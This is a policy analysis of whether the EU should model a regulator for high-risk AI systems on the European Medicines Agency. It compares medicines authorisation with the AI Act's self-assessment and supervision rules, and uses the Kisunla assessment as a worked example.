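# The European Medicines Agency as a model for a single European regulator of high-risk AI systems

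## How the EU regulates medicines and AI, and the proposal to copy one for the other

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which began work in 1995, coordinates the scientific assessment of medicines in the European Union (EU). Several legal scholars and policy researchers want the EU to create an agency for artificial intelligence as well, and one has proposed the EMA as the model. The proposal covers AI systems that can endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores loan applicants. Under current EU law, the company that makes such a system usually checks it alone, with no review by a public body before it goes on sale.

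### Medicines: a public decision before the first sale

A 1965 directive, which followed the thalidomide disaster, made it unlawful to sell a medicine in what is now the EU unless a public authority had first authorised it. This permit, called a marketing authorisation, covers one product, made in a stated way and sold for stated uses. To get it, the company has to show with data that the product is of consistent quality, that it works, and that its benefits outweigh its harms. The authorisation also fixes what the company may tell doctors and patients about which diseases the medicine treats, at what dose, and with what warnings. There are a few exceptions to the authorisation requirement, for example for gravely ill patients who have no other treatment.

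Every member state has a national medicines agency (Germany has two) that employs assessors, inspects factories and monitors the medicines sold in its territory. The EMA depends on these agencies for most of the experts who assess medicines. Member states also nominate the members of the CHMP, the committee that produces the EMA's scientific opinions on human medicines. The EMA cannot authorise medicines itself, so it sends its opinion to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which decides whether to authorise the medicine in every member state.

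Lawyers call this route the centralised procedure, which involves one application, one assessment and one decision. Most new medicines take it, but many generics (copies of older medicines) still go through national agencies, which can rely on one another's work. An "EMA for AI" would therefore be less centralised than the phrase suggests, because much of the expertise would stay in national agencies and a body other than the EU agency would give final approval.

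### AI: risk classes, self-assessment and national supervision

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the harm they might do. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second level is high-risk systems, which companies may sell if the systems meet a list of requirements. The third level carries transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The Act imposes few or no requirements on everything else. General-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and much other software, have separate rules.

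An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may serve one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting CVs. These uses span eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Annex I lists older EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is also high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside check.

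Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, such as an employer that uses the system to sort job applications, has fewer. Before sale, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. For some products, a notified body does this check. This is an organisation, usually a private company, that a member state has designated for this purpose, and the provider pays its fee.

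Within Annex III, notified bodies have a role only for biometric systems. Recital 43 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI" that amended the Act from 27 July 2026, confirms this. Even biometric systems do not always need assessment by a notified body. Under Article 43 of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), a provider that has applied harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies write to set out the law's requirements in detail, may choose to do the check in-house. In the other seven areas, the in-house check is the only procedure. The provider assembles the technical file, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and generally enters the system in an EU database.

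Annex I products follow their own sector's procedure. A notified body will normally assess the AI in a surgical robot, because medical device law requires it. But the 2026 amending regulation makes clear that the AI inside a product does not by itself trigger an outside check. If the sector's law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, it can still do so, provided that it has also applied standards (or equivalent Commission specifications) covering the AI Act's requirements.

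After sale, national market surveillance authorities take over. They can demand documents, investigate, and order an unlawful system off the market. By early 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had formally designated their authorities, according to a policy brief from the think tank interface. Most of the 19 states that had designated or proposed a model divided the job among existing regulators, as many as 14 of them in one country. Poland and Lithuania each chose a single authority.

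Opinions differ on whether this variety is a defect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of several AI governance regimes, contrasts Spain, which created a central AI agency, with Finland, which left oversight with its sectoral regulators. It counts member states' freedom to choose in the Act's favour, along with the backup that many overlapping bodies provide. But it also notes that the power to correct mistakes lies partly with institutions that most member states have yet to create, which rather weakens the point about backup.

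The AI Office is the main body at EU level. It supervises general-purpose AI models and, since August 2026, certain AI systems. It is not independent of the European Commission, whose *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) placed it inside the department for communications networks, content and technology. An AI Board coordinates the national authorities. There is also a scientific panel of independent experts and an advisory forum of companies, academics and civil society, whose roles the Commission describes as expert support and advice.

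The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now puts the last main milestone in August 2028, with one later deadline for older systems used by public authorities.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, duties on AI literacy, the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; deadline for member states to designate authorities |
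| 2 August 2026 | General date of application of the Act |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban: systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Annex III rules were originally due in August 2026. According to Recital 40 of the 2026 amending regulation, they were delayed because standards, guidance and the national authorities were late. There is also a generous exemption for systems already on the market. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date, the high-risk rules do not apply to that system until the provider significantly changes its design. The 2030 deadline is the exception.

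Because of that timetable, there is still little evidence of how well the AI Act works. The centralised procedure for medicines has produced three decades of decisions, but nobody has yet had to put a high-risk AI system through the Act's conformity assessment. Claims that self-assessment will fail or work well are therefore predictions.

### Permission and declaration

The basic difference between the two systems is who checks a product before it goes on sale. A public authority must approve a new drug, while a company that makes recruitment software assesses its own product. If the company does this badly, the first official to notice will probably work for a market surveillance authority, and will notice only after employers have used the software on real applicants.

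The EU chose to regulate AI through its existing product safety system rather than require public authorisation, as it does for medicines. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the AI Act as a module of the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general system for product safety, which rests on a decision and a regulation of 2008. The Act deliberately adopts the framework's whole apparatus, including CE marks, declarations of conformity and notified bodies. Medical devices go through the same kind of system, even implants that can kill a patient if they fail. The EU therefore already protects health in two ways, with public authorisation for medicines and certification, mostly by private bodies, for devices. Anyone who proposes regulating AI like medicines has to explain why it resembles them more than it resembles medical devices.

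A second complication is that central authorisation would not give AI providers wider market access. The centralised procedure appeals to drug companies partly because it spares them separate applications in up to 27 countries. An AI system that carries the CE mark can already circulate throughout the single market without needing approval in any country, so central authorisation would add a step for its provider. The case for it has to rest on benefits to the public, either better assessment before sale or more even supervision afterwards.

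There is some evidence on how evenly member states enforce EU rules, though it comes from data protection rather than AI. In *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026), Kai Zenner, who runs the office of a member of the European Parliament, and the technology policy analyst Maria Koomen compared national enforcement of EU data protection law. They report that the German, Spanish and Italian authorities issued 416, 281 and 140 fines in 2024, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. Raw counts exaggerate the contrast, since Germany has far more companies to fine than Malta, but population alone does not explain why Spain issued twice as many fines as Italy. The comparison is relevant to AI because the AI Act gives similar work to similar national authorities, and in some countries to the same ones.

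### Proposals for a European AI agency

Calls for an EU AI agency predate the AI Act. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to create an agency for robotics and AI, and the Commission replied that an expert group would be enough (Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues, *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). The Commission's 2020 white paper favoured a forum of national authorities, which became the AI Board in its 2021 draft of the Act. During negotiations, the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed replacing the Board with an AI Office that would have its own legal personality, staff and budget. DIGITAL SME, which represents small technology firms, welcomed the plan in *The case for an EU AI Agency*. The final Act kept the name "AI Office" but did not make the office independent.

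The most detailed early design came from SHERPA, an EU-funded research project on AI ethics. Its November 2020 briefing, *A European Agency for AI*, gives terms of reference for an agency that would advise the EU institutions, issue guidance on legal concepts, identify red lines for AI that violates human rights, and run an alert system for AI risks. The agency would also write common criteria for risk and conformity assessment and help to coordinate the national authorities. It would have a management board, a secretariat, a scientific and technical committee, and a separate committee for conformity and risk assessment. Its functions are quite different from the EMA's, although its structure is a little similar. The agency would write the criteria and monitor how others apply them, but it would not issue opinions that decide whether a product may go on sale, and its listed functions include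 no power to authorise, prohibit or fine.

The article by Stahl and colleagues, which grew out of the same work, describes a body with "mainly soft law powers", meaning guidance and recommendations. It argues in favour that supervising AI requires a combination of technical, legal and ethical knowledge that few national bodies can assemble, and that a truly independent regulator could demand access to the inner workings of an algorithm and vouch for it publicly. The arguments against are that a new agency might duplicate existing regulators, overburden small firms, fall under the influence of the industry it oversees, or give false assurances that a system is trustworthy. The last objection would apply more strongly to an agency that authorises systems than to one that advises, because a permit is a much stronger assurance than a guideline.

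The evidence behind the design is thin. Stahl and colleagues consulted 13 members of their project's stakeholder board and a focus group of five experts, interviewed ten people, and then invited open comment. This is a reasonable way to draft terms of reference, but it cannot show that an agency would supervise AI better than national authorities do. Stahl and colleagues do not claim that it can, since their article is about how to design such a body. They review seven earlier proposals, including one for an "FDA for Algorithms", named after the American regulator that authorises medicines, so the comparison with drugs was being made well before anyone applied it to the EMA.

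The legal scholar Fabian Lütz proposes an EU Agency for Algorithms modelled on the EMA in *Towards a European Agency for Algorithms*, a draft paper from August 2023. Specific AI systems would need authorisation before sale. The University of Lausanne's repository lists the paper as unpublished, and it predates the EU's agreement on the final AI Act. It is still the closest match to the idea of copying medicines law, but its reasons are not equally good and should be assessed separately.

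One reason is that AI, like a drug, brings both benefits and side effects, and medicines law has long experience of weighing the two in an authorisation procedure. However, cars and pesticides also have both, and the EU regulates each of them differently. Lütz also likens AI to "drugs or medical devices", although the EMA does not authorise devices. If the likeness to devices is the relevant one, it supports the system of notified bodies that the AI Act already uses.

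The argument from expertise is stronger. The draft proposes a single agency that shares competence with the member states and has enough staff, money, powers and independence to understand AI systems and act. Lütz prefers this to dividing the work between competition and data protection authorities, which would each handle only part of the problem. The argument depends on expertise being scarce, as the slow start of the national authorities suggests it is, rather than on AI being like a drug.

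The draft's most original contribution is "AI-vigilance", which Lütz adapts from pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects once patients are taking them. AI-vigilance means detecting the harm that AI systems do to people, assessing its severity and cause, and preventing it. The adverse effect that most concerns Lütz is discrimination, including discrimination against women. The principle is meant to shape the whole agency, including authorisation, so approval before sale and monitoring afterwards would be parts of one system.

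Georgios Pavlidis, a law professor in Cyprus, approaches the question through the design of EU institutions. After an earlier working paper on supranational supervision, Pavlidis returned to the subject in *Guardians of the Digital Frontier* (2024), once the AI Act had passed. In *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency* (2025), which also circulated as a preprint in 2026, Pavlidis argues that the EU still needs a stronger agency even though it now has an AI Office. The benefits listed are more coherent policy, better capacity to assess risks, international cooperation, and less dependence on foreign technology, which EU officials call technological sovereignty, but not authorisation before sale. Pavlidis would mainly centralise analysis and policy, in a stronger agency than today's AI Office.

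A separate, livelier debate in 2026 has been about who should enforce EU digital law against the largest online platforms and the providers of general-purpose AI models. Zenner and Koomen want to turn an existing EU executive agency into a Digital Enforcement Agency that could investigate these companies, audit them and enforce the law against them. Their main complaint is that the Commission enforces digital law while it negotiates on trade with the United States, where most of the companies have their headquarters. They also discuss a plan from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, for a European Digital Agency working alongside consolidated national regulators, and note that CERRE's members include companies such an agency would supervise.

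In *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), the economic think tank Bruegel shares the worry about political pressure. It recommends an independent agency for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but finds that one "may be currently unsuitable" for the AI Act. Bruegel judges an agency by whether it would improve enforcement and whether it is legally and technically feasible, and it doubts that one for the AI Act would meet both criteria for now.

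These plans borrow from financial supervision. Bruegel's models are the EU's securities regulator and its new anti-money-laundering authority, and CERRE's is the joint supervision of large banks. Financial supervisors monitor a limited number of firms and punish misconduct, whereas the EMA assesses products one application at a time, and most of its work has nothing to do with misconduct. A Digital Enforcement Agency would barely affect the maker of a CV-sorting tool, while an authority on Lütz's plan might have to approve the tool before it could be sold. Any version would meet resistance because, as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, national capitals and Brussels are both reluctant to give up powers and member states do not want to pay for a new body.

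So of the proposals that deal with AI systems in general, only one asks for public permission in advance. The others would centralise advice, coordination or risk analysis. The choice is less all-or-nothing than this makes it sound, because medicines law itself does not centralise everything: it splits the work, and each part could in principle move to the centre on its own. A European regulator of high-risk AI would have to divide these tasks with the member states:

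- choosing which systems go to the centre and which stay with national authorities;
- assessing a system before it goes on sale;
- taking the legal decision to authorise it;
- handling the changes that the provider makes afterwards;
- finding harm in use, and restricting or withdrawing the system;
- recruiting the experts, and paying for all of this.

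## Choosing which AI systems the central regulator handles

Medicines law and the AI Act both assign some products to an EU body and leave the rest to national authorities, but they use different criteria. For a medicine, the assignment depends on how the company makes it, whether its active substance is new, and which disease it treats. For an AI system, since July 2026, it has depended mostly on who developed the underlying model and whether the system runs inside a very large online platform.

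### The medicines list and the national routes

Annex I of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004), the law that governs the EMA, lists the medicines that need an EU authorisation. Companies must use the centralised procedure for:

- medicines made by certain biotechnological processes, such as recombinant DNA technology and monoclonal antibody methods;
- advanced therapies, meaning gene therapies, cell therapies and engineered tissues;
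- medicines with a new active substance (the ingredient that produces the effect) for AIDS, cancer, neurodegenerative disorders, diabetes, immune diseases or viral diseases;
- orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases.

A substance counts as "new" if no medicine containing it was authorised in the EU on 20 May 2004, so officials can settle most cases by checking the authorisation records.

Companies may choose the centralised procedure for other medicines that qualify. A medicine with a new active substance, such as one for high blood pressure, qualifies automatically. Otherwise the company has to show that its product is a significant innovation, or that EU authorisation would serve patients' health across the Union. For a generic copy of a centrally authorised medicine, the company can use either the centralised procedure or national agencies. If it chooses national agencies, the copy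 must carry essentially the same product information as the original, and the same name in every country where the company applies.

The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) sets out three routes for medicines that go to national agencies. A company that wants to sell in one country applies to that country's agency. To expand later, it uses mutual recognition, in which the first agency shares its assessment and the others accept it unless they see a potential serious risk to public health. If no member state has authorised the medicine yet, the company can use the decentralised procedure to apply in several countries at once, and one agency leads the assessment for all of them. Disputes that the agencies cannot settle go to the CHMP. Most medicines on sale in the EU have national authorisations, either because they are older than the EMA or because they fall outside its list.

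Member states still set the price of a centrally authorised drug and decide which uses and pack sizes, if any, their health systems will pay for. So although EU authorisation lets a company sell the drug throughout the EU, patients in some countries may wait years for it or never get it.

The mandatory list has grown in steps. It covered biotechnology when the EMA opened in 1995. The 2004 regulation added orphan medicines and new substances for four disease groups, a 2007 law added advanced therapies, and new substances for immune and viral diseases followed in May 2008. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), the European Parliament gave final approval to a new medicines regulation on 25 November 2026, and most of it will apply from December 2028. The final compromise text, published as the Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for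 the authorisation and supervision* (2026), drops the disease condition for future substances, so every new active substance would go to the EMA. The exceptions are substances in allergen and herbal products, which would always stay national. The list would also gain priority antimicrobials and medicines with a special authorisation for use in children.

### What the AI Office supervises

The AI Act has no such list of difficult or novel products. Instead, Article 75(1), as amended in 2026, gives the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems under two rules. The same-developer rule covers a system built on a general-purpose AI model if the same company or corporate group developed both. The platform rule covers any AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine, meaning a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has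 designated under the Digital Services Act.

It is sensible for the Commission to supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. The Commission is already solely responsible for general-purpose models, and an official investigating a chatbot will often need to examine the model behind it. Dealing with the company is simpler if one authority handles both. It is also sensible for the Commission to supervise AI inside the largest platforms, because it already enforces the Digital Services Act against them. Recital 32 of the amending regulation makes the risk assessments and audits required by that Act the starting point for assessing the platforms' AI.

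The same-developer rule has four exceptions, which leave these systems with national authorities:

- AI related to Annex I products, such as medical devices;
- systems used in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions, so far as they fall under Article 74(6) of the Act;
- systems for the administration of justice.

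The third exception seems to contain a drafting error. It cites Article 74(6), which concerns financial institutions, but the supervision of police and border systems is in Article 74(8). Read literally, the exception would cover banks instead of the police, which lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended. The fourth exception covers only courts, although Annex III puts courts and elections under one heading. The AI Office would therefore supervise a tool for influencing voters if a company built it on its own general-purpose model.

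None of the four exceptions applies to the platform rule.

The AI Office has exclusive competence over the provider, and over a deployer only if the deployer is the provider or belongs to the same group. National authorities still supervise all other deployers. For example, if an employer screens applicants with software from a company that also makes the underlying model, the AI Office supervises the software company and a national authority supervises the employer. If that authority suspects the software is at fault, it can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

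Several governments criticized this arrangement during negotiations, though Spain had no objection. The Council of the EU's *(Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), a compilation of comments from 21 member states on a February draft, records Germany's complaint that the supervisor would depend on who developed the model rather than on the system's risk. Germany also expected more and more systems to move to the AI Office as companies in other sectors developed general-purpose models. Czechia and Italy pointed out that the draft did not define "undertaking", the word that determines which companies count as one group.

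Austria wanted police, border and judicial AI systems to remain under independent national authorities, because a market surveillance authority learns a great deal about the internal workings of the bodies it supervises. It did not regard the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, as independent of politics. The Netherlands proposed a milder version, in which national authorities would keep their powers alongside the Office's in these areas and in public benefits. The February draft exempted only Annex I products and critical infrastructure. The final text added the other two exceptions, which address some of these concerns but do not cover public benefits or software that a private model developer sells to the police.

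### Six systems under two rules

If the EU wrote a list for AI modelled on the one for the EMA, the EU regulator would handle all remote biometric identification, much as the EMA handles all biotechnology medicines. It would also handle any high-risk system that is the first to use a particular model or technique for its purpose, the equivalent of a medicine with a new active substance. Later systems that use the same model or technique for the same purpose could go to national authorities, as generic medicines can.

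Two of the six systems are identical CV-screening tools that run on the same new model, which nobody has used for hiring before. A small firm sells one, and the model's maker sells the other. The third system is a credit scorer that a bank built for itself with a well-established machine-learning method. The fourth is a remote face recognition system from a specialist firm, and it does not use a general-purpose model. The fifth is a medical device company's diagnostic imaging tool, which is based on a new technique. The sixth is a chatbot that answers everyday questions inside a very large platform.

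| System | Provider's supervisor under the AI Act | Under an EMA-style list |
|---|---|---|
| CV screening, small firm using another company's model | National authority | EU regulator |
| CV screening, from the model's maker | AI Office | EU regulator |
| Bank's own credit scorer | National financial supervisor | National authority |
| Remote face recognition | National authority | EU regulator |
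| Diagnostic imaging tool | National authority for medical devices | EU regulator |
| Chatbot inside a very large platform | AI Office | Not on the list |

The two rules agree on only two of the six, the model maker's CV tool and the bank's scorer.

The CV tools are the clearest example of a flaw in the present law. They do the same job with the same model and can wrong the same applicants, but they have different supervisors. If the model's maker bought the small firm, supervision of the firm's tool would move to the AI Office even if its code stayed the same. If the maker later switched its own tool to a rival's model, supervision of that tool would move to a national authority.

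Credit scoring raises a similar problem. During the negotiations, Ireland asked whether the AI Office or the financial supervisor would be responsible for a credit-scoring system built on its developer's own model. The final text resolves this for systems that a financial institution provides. But a bank may buy its system from a technology company that made both the system and the model. Under the wording of Article 75(1), the AI Office then supervises the seller while the financial supervisor supervises the bank, and a rejected borrower's complaint could concern either the seller or the bank.

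National authorities supervise the face recognition system and the AI Office supervises the chatbot, which looks like the wrong way round. Face recognition here means remote biometric identification. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole Act, includes the definition: identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. The Act bans most real-time use of it by police in public places, but other uses are lawful, and a false match can lead to an arrest. The chatbot may have to do little more than tell users that it is a machine. The result is defensible on the basis of reach, which is what the platform rule follows. A small defect in a chatbot with 50 million users may do more total harm than a serious one in a system that a single airport uses.

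National authorities supervise the imaging tool even if a general-purpose model developer makes it, because of the exception for Annex I products. The platform rule has no exceptions, so a skin-cancer checker that legally counts as a medical device would come under the AI Office if a very large search engine embedded it, but not if it were sold as a separate app. National device authorities would enforce medical device law in both cases, so the search engine's version would have two supervisors.

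An EMA-style list would treat the CV tools alike if their providers applied at the same time. If one provider applied first, it would go through the full central assessment, and the other could then use the easier national route. Drug companies are in the same position, but medicines law compensates the first company with years of protection against copies. The AI Act has no similar protection, so an AI provider would have a reason to let a competitor go first.

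The more serious difficulty is that an established method is weaker evidence of safety in AI than an established substance is in medicine. A generic contains the same active substance as the original, so the original's trials provide a good deal of evidence about the copy. But two credit scorers that use the same method can behave quite differently, because each has learned from its own bank's past lending, so one may treat women unfairly even if the other does not. If its method is established, the bank's scorer could do serious harm without qualifying for central assessment. It is also unclear what would count as new. Developers often adjust an existing model with extra training, and a regulator with a register of models could not tell whether the result is new as easily as the EMA can tell whether a substance is.

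The imaging tool would also create a practical problem, because the EU regulator would approve the software while a notified body certified the scanner that contains it, even though doctors use the two as one product. Medical devices are probably best left out of any central AI list unless the EU also centralises device certification.

The EMA's list only determines which authority assesses a medicine, whereas a central AI list would usually determine whether any public body examines a system before sale. AI providers near the boundary would therefore have much stronger reasons than drug companies to argue that their products fall outside the list. Few would volunteer for central assessment, since the CE mark already lets them sell throughout the EU. Small firms might, if they need an official approval to win over cautious customers.

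### Options for a better rule

The least disruptive option is to keep Article 75(1) and fix it. Lawmakers could correct the reference to Article 74(6), define "undertaking", extend the medical device exception to platforms, and assign every credit-scoring system to the financial supervisor, regardless of who built it. This would preserve the present rule's advantage, that one authority can examine a model and the same company's products together, but it would not solve the problem of the two CV tools.

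The EU could sort systems by use, choosing certain uses from Annex III and sending every system in them to the central regulator, regardless of who made the model. Germany's criticism suggests this approach, although Germany itself opposed further centralisation and wanted oversight of finance to stay national. Providers could tell in advance which regulator they would face, and competitors would have the same supervisor. But some of the riskiest uses, in policing, migration and the courts, are the ones that Austria and the Netherlands least want to hand over. A list that governments would accept might include hiring and credit but not policing, which would make it hard to defend as a list of the most dangerous uses.

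Estonia suggested that the AI Office should be responsible only in cases with cross-border aspects. This fits the EU principle that the Union should act only where member states cannot do the job well enough. A system that one city uses to allocate school places would stay with national authorities. But software is easily sold across borders, and a provider with one foreign customer would meet a loose version of the test. A threshold based on the number of people a system assesses would work better than one based on customers, because a hiring tool with 200 corporate clients may screen millions of applicants. That threshold would be a reasonable way to assign supervision, but it would work poorly for assessment before sale because the numbers are available only after the system has been in use.

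Ireland proposed that the AI Office should act on systems on very large platforms only if the authority in the provider's home country had not. Many of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so this would give Ireland the first say over a large share of the cases. One reason for centralising is that national enforcement is uneven, and waiting for the home authority to fail to act seems a slow way to fix that.

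The EU could also copy the decentralised procedure from medicines law, an option the debate has largely missed. One national authority would assess a system on behalf of several, and the others would accept the result unless they saw a serious risk. This would suit systems that matter in more than one country but do not justify a central assessment, and it would let a country with few AI specialists rely on one with many. However, it would only work if national authorities assessed systems before sale, which they do not do for most Annex III systems.

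On balance, a short list of uses looks like the best way to choose systems for assessment before sale, with the same-developer and platform rules kept for supervision afterwards. Remote biometric identification is the obvious first entry, at least for private and commercial users, because it is technically demanding and the Act already provides for outside checks. Hiring and credit could follow if the regulator proved able to handle the volume. Providers and national authorities could also have the option of referring novel systems to the regulator. The EMA offers a precedent, since its CHMP must take due account of member states' requests for a scientific opinion.

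Member states would still make some choices about systems on the list. EU approval of a CV tool would not oblige a public employment service to buy it, just as authorisation of a drug does not oblige a health system to pay for it. Article 2(11) of the AI Act also lets member states keep or introduce rules that better protect workers when employers use AI.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III through delegated acts, which take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. This procedure is reasonable for a list of risky uses, but would be less reasonable for a list that divides power between the Commission and the member states, because the Commission could enlarge its own remit. Under the 2004 medicines regulation, the Commission can only propose changes to the list of diseases, and the Parliament and the Council decide.

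## Assessing a product before it is sold

Two teams from different countries assess most new medicines before the EMA gives an opinion, and the EMA then publishes the reasoning. The company that wants to sell a high-risk AI system is usually the only one that assesses it.

### The EMA's procedure

The CHMP begins by appointing a rapporteur, the member whose team leads the assessment, and usually a co-rapporteur. Under EMA's *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles* (2025), members volunteer and the committee's chair chooses among them, based partly on each team's scientific competence and record of delivering reports on time. For a full application, the two must come from different national delegations, but either can recruit assessors from other countries.

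Companies can ask the EMA for scientific advice while they plan their trials, so an assessor could judge a trial that he or she had helped to design. The EMA revised its policy in February 2025, following a recommendation from the European Ombudsman. In principle, it now avoids choosing either of a product's two assessors from the people who coordinated the advice on that product. If nobody else has comparable expertise, it can make an exception for one of the two assessors, but not for both.

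Copies of existing medicines get fewer assessors. A generic has a rapporteur but no co-rapporteur, and the same rapporteur normally handles later generics with the same active substance. In March 2025 the EMA also began testing the use of single rapporteurs for some biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines.

According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, the assessment takes up to 210 "active" days, a figure that leaves out the time the company spends answering questions:

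1. By day 120, the rapporteur and co-rapporteur write separate reports on the company's evidence. Two members of PRAC, the EMA's committee on the safety of medicines in use, assess the company's plan for managing risks. Other CHMP members act as peer reviewers and check the reasoning. The CHMP then merges the two reports into one and sends the company a list of questions.
2. The clock stops, usually for three months, while the company answers.
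3. By day 180, the rapporteurs have assessed the answers and both committees have commented. The CHMP usually sends a second list, of outstanding issues, and the clock stops again for about a month.
4. If serious objections remain, the company may have to defend its application in person. The committee can also consult outside specialists, doctors and patients.
5. By day 210, the CHMP adopts its opinion.

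The rapporteurs can also recommend an inspection of a factory or a trial site, which inspectors from the national agencies carry out.

A positive opinion specifies who may take the medicine and on what conditions, what the leaflet will say, and which further studies the company must still carry out. The committee usually agrees by consensus. Otherwise, the majority view prevails, and the EMA publishes the dissenting members' opinions and names. A company that disagrees with the opinion has 15 days to request a re-examination. A new rapporteur and co-rapporteur then look only at the points the company has raised, and the company cannot submit new data.

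### Kisunla, from application to authorisation

Kisunla is Eli Lilly's drug for early Alzheimer's disease. EMA's 246-page *Assessment report Kisunla* (2025) gives a date for each step of the first assessment. The last two dates below come from EMA's web page *Kisunla*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 July 2023 | Lilly applies |
| 17 August 2023 | The assessment starts |
| 6 and 21 November 2023 | The rapporteur and co-rapporteur circulate their separate reports |
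| 14 December 2023 | The CHMP agrees its list of questions |
| 22 February 2024 | Lilly answers |
| 25 April 2024 | The CHMP agrees a list of outstanding issues |
| 8 November 2024 | Lilly answers |
| 12 December 2024 | The CHMP agrees a second list, a day after hearing Lilly in person |
| 27 January 2025 | Lilly answers |
| 27 March 2025 | The CHMP gives a negative opinion |
| 10 April 2025 | Lilly requests a re-examination |
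| 24 July 2025 | The CHMP gives a positive opinion |
| 24 September 2025 | The European Commission authorises Kisunla |

The first assessment took 588 days from start to negative opinion. For 313 of those days the committee was waiting for Lilly, which spent 197 days on a single round of questions that companies generally answer within a month.

The main evidence was a trial in which 1,736 patients received either Kisunla or a placebo. On a scale from 0 to 144 that measures memory and daily functioning, patients on Kisunla had declined by 11 points on average after 18 months, and those on placebo by 13. The committee had to weigh this modest benefit against swelling and bleeding in the brain, which are common with Kisunla and sometimes serious. The risk is lower in people with one or no copies of the ApoE4 gene.

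According to the report, Lilly first applied to treat only people with no copy of the gene. The CHMP turned this down, but after re-examining the application at Lilly's request, it accepted the drug for people with one copy as well. The EMA concluded that precautions could reduce the risk enough in this larger group. Patients need a genetic test and repeated brain scans, and must stop treatment after 18 months. Lilly has to run a controlled access programme and carry out another safety study.

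The committee therefore reached opposite conclusions within four months, without new trial data. The case was close, and anyone can read the arguments on both sides, even if the reversal may look bad for the procedure. The case also shows that much of the EMA's work is deciding who should use a product and with what precautions.

### What the 2025 figures show

EMA's *Human Medicines in 2025* (2026) counts 104 positive opinions, 7 negative ones and 22 withdrawn applications. A measure of how strict the EMA is should include withdrawals, because a company that expects a negative opinion can withdraw first, although some withdraw for commercial reasons. Counting both, 29 of 133 applications (22%) failed, whereas only 6% of the EMA's opinions were negative.

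Even that figure probably understates how hard it is to get a new kind of medicine approved. Biosimilars and generics made up 51 of the 104 positive opinions, and these copies seldom fail. The CHMP has approved 165 of the 181 biosimilars it has assessed since 2005. If 2025 was a typical year for copies, roughly 30% of the other applications failed. This estimate counts Kisunla as a success, despite its negative opinion in March.

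These figures do not measure how often the committee was wrong. They also leave out the medicines that companies abandoned because they knew the evidence would not satisfy the EMA, which may be the larger effect. But the public can see that the procedure stops a fair number of products, and which ones. Self-assessment of AI will produce no comparable record. If a hiring tool fails its provider's own check, the provider can fix it, shelve it or find a reason to pass it anyway, without telling anyone outside the company.

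### The new medicines law

The EU published the new medicines regulation and a directive on 3 December 2026, and both enter into force on 23 December. When most of the rules start to apply two years later, the standard assessment will shrink from 210 active days to 180, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026). The EMA's five scientific committees for human medicines will become two, the CHMP and PRAC. Working parties of specialists that advise the CHMP will replace the committee for orphan medicines, for example.

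EMA expects the simpler structure to make the shorter timetable possible and to free experts to advise companies earlier. Patients and health professionals will also have more representatives on the two committees. Accelerated assessment, for medicines of major public health interest, will still take 150 days, according to *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a set of slides by DG SANTE, the Commission's health department. It will therefore be 30 days shorter than the standard procedure, down from 60.

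The time saved is small compared with the time companies take to answer. Citeline's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines* reports that in 2022 the average clock-stop time was longer than the average assessment time. Cutting a month from active assessment would have made little difference to Kisunla, which took 26 months from application to authorisation.

The committee reform is more relevant to AI. Laws on rare diseases, children's medicines and advanced therapies each gave the EMA another committee, and the EU is now undoing this. The EMA's experience suggests that a new AI regulator should start with a single committee and give it specialist advisers, rather than create separate committees for hiring, credit and biometrics. That committee should also have seats for people whom AI systems assess, such as job applicants and borrowers, much as patients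 have seats at the EMA.

### Who checks an AI system

In seven of the eight areas of Annex III, the provider checks its own system. The eighth is biometrics, where systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions may need an outside check by a notified body. The provider can still check its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Because those standards are late, notified bodies may get most of their biometric work in the first years and lose much of it once the standards exist.

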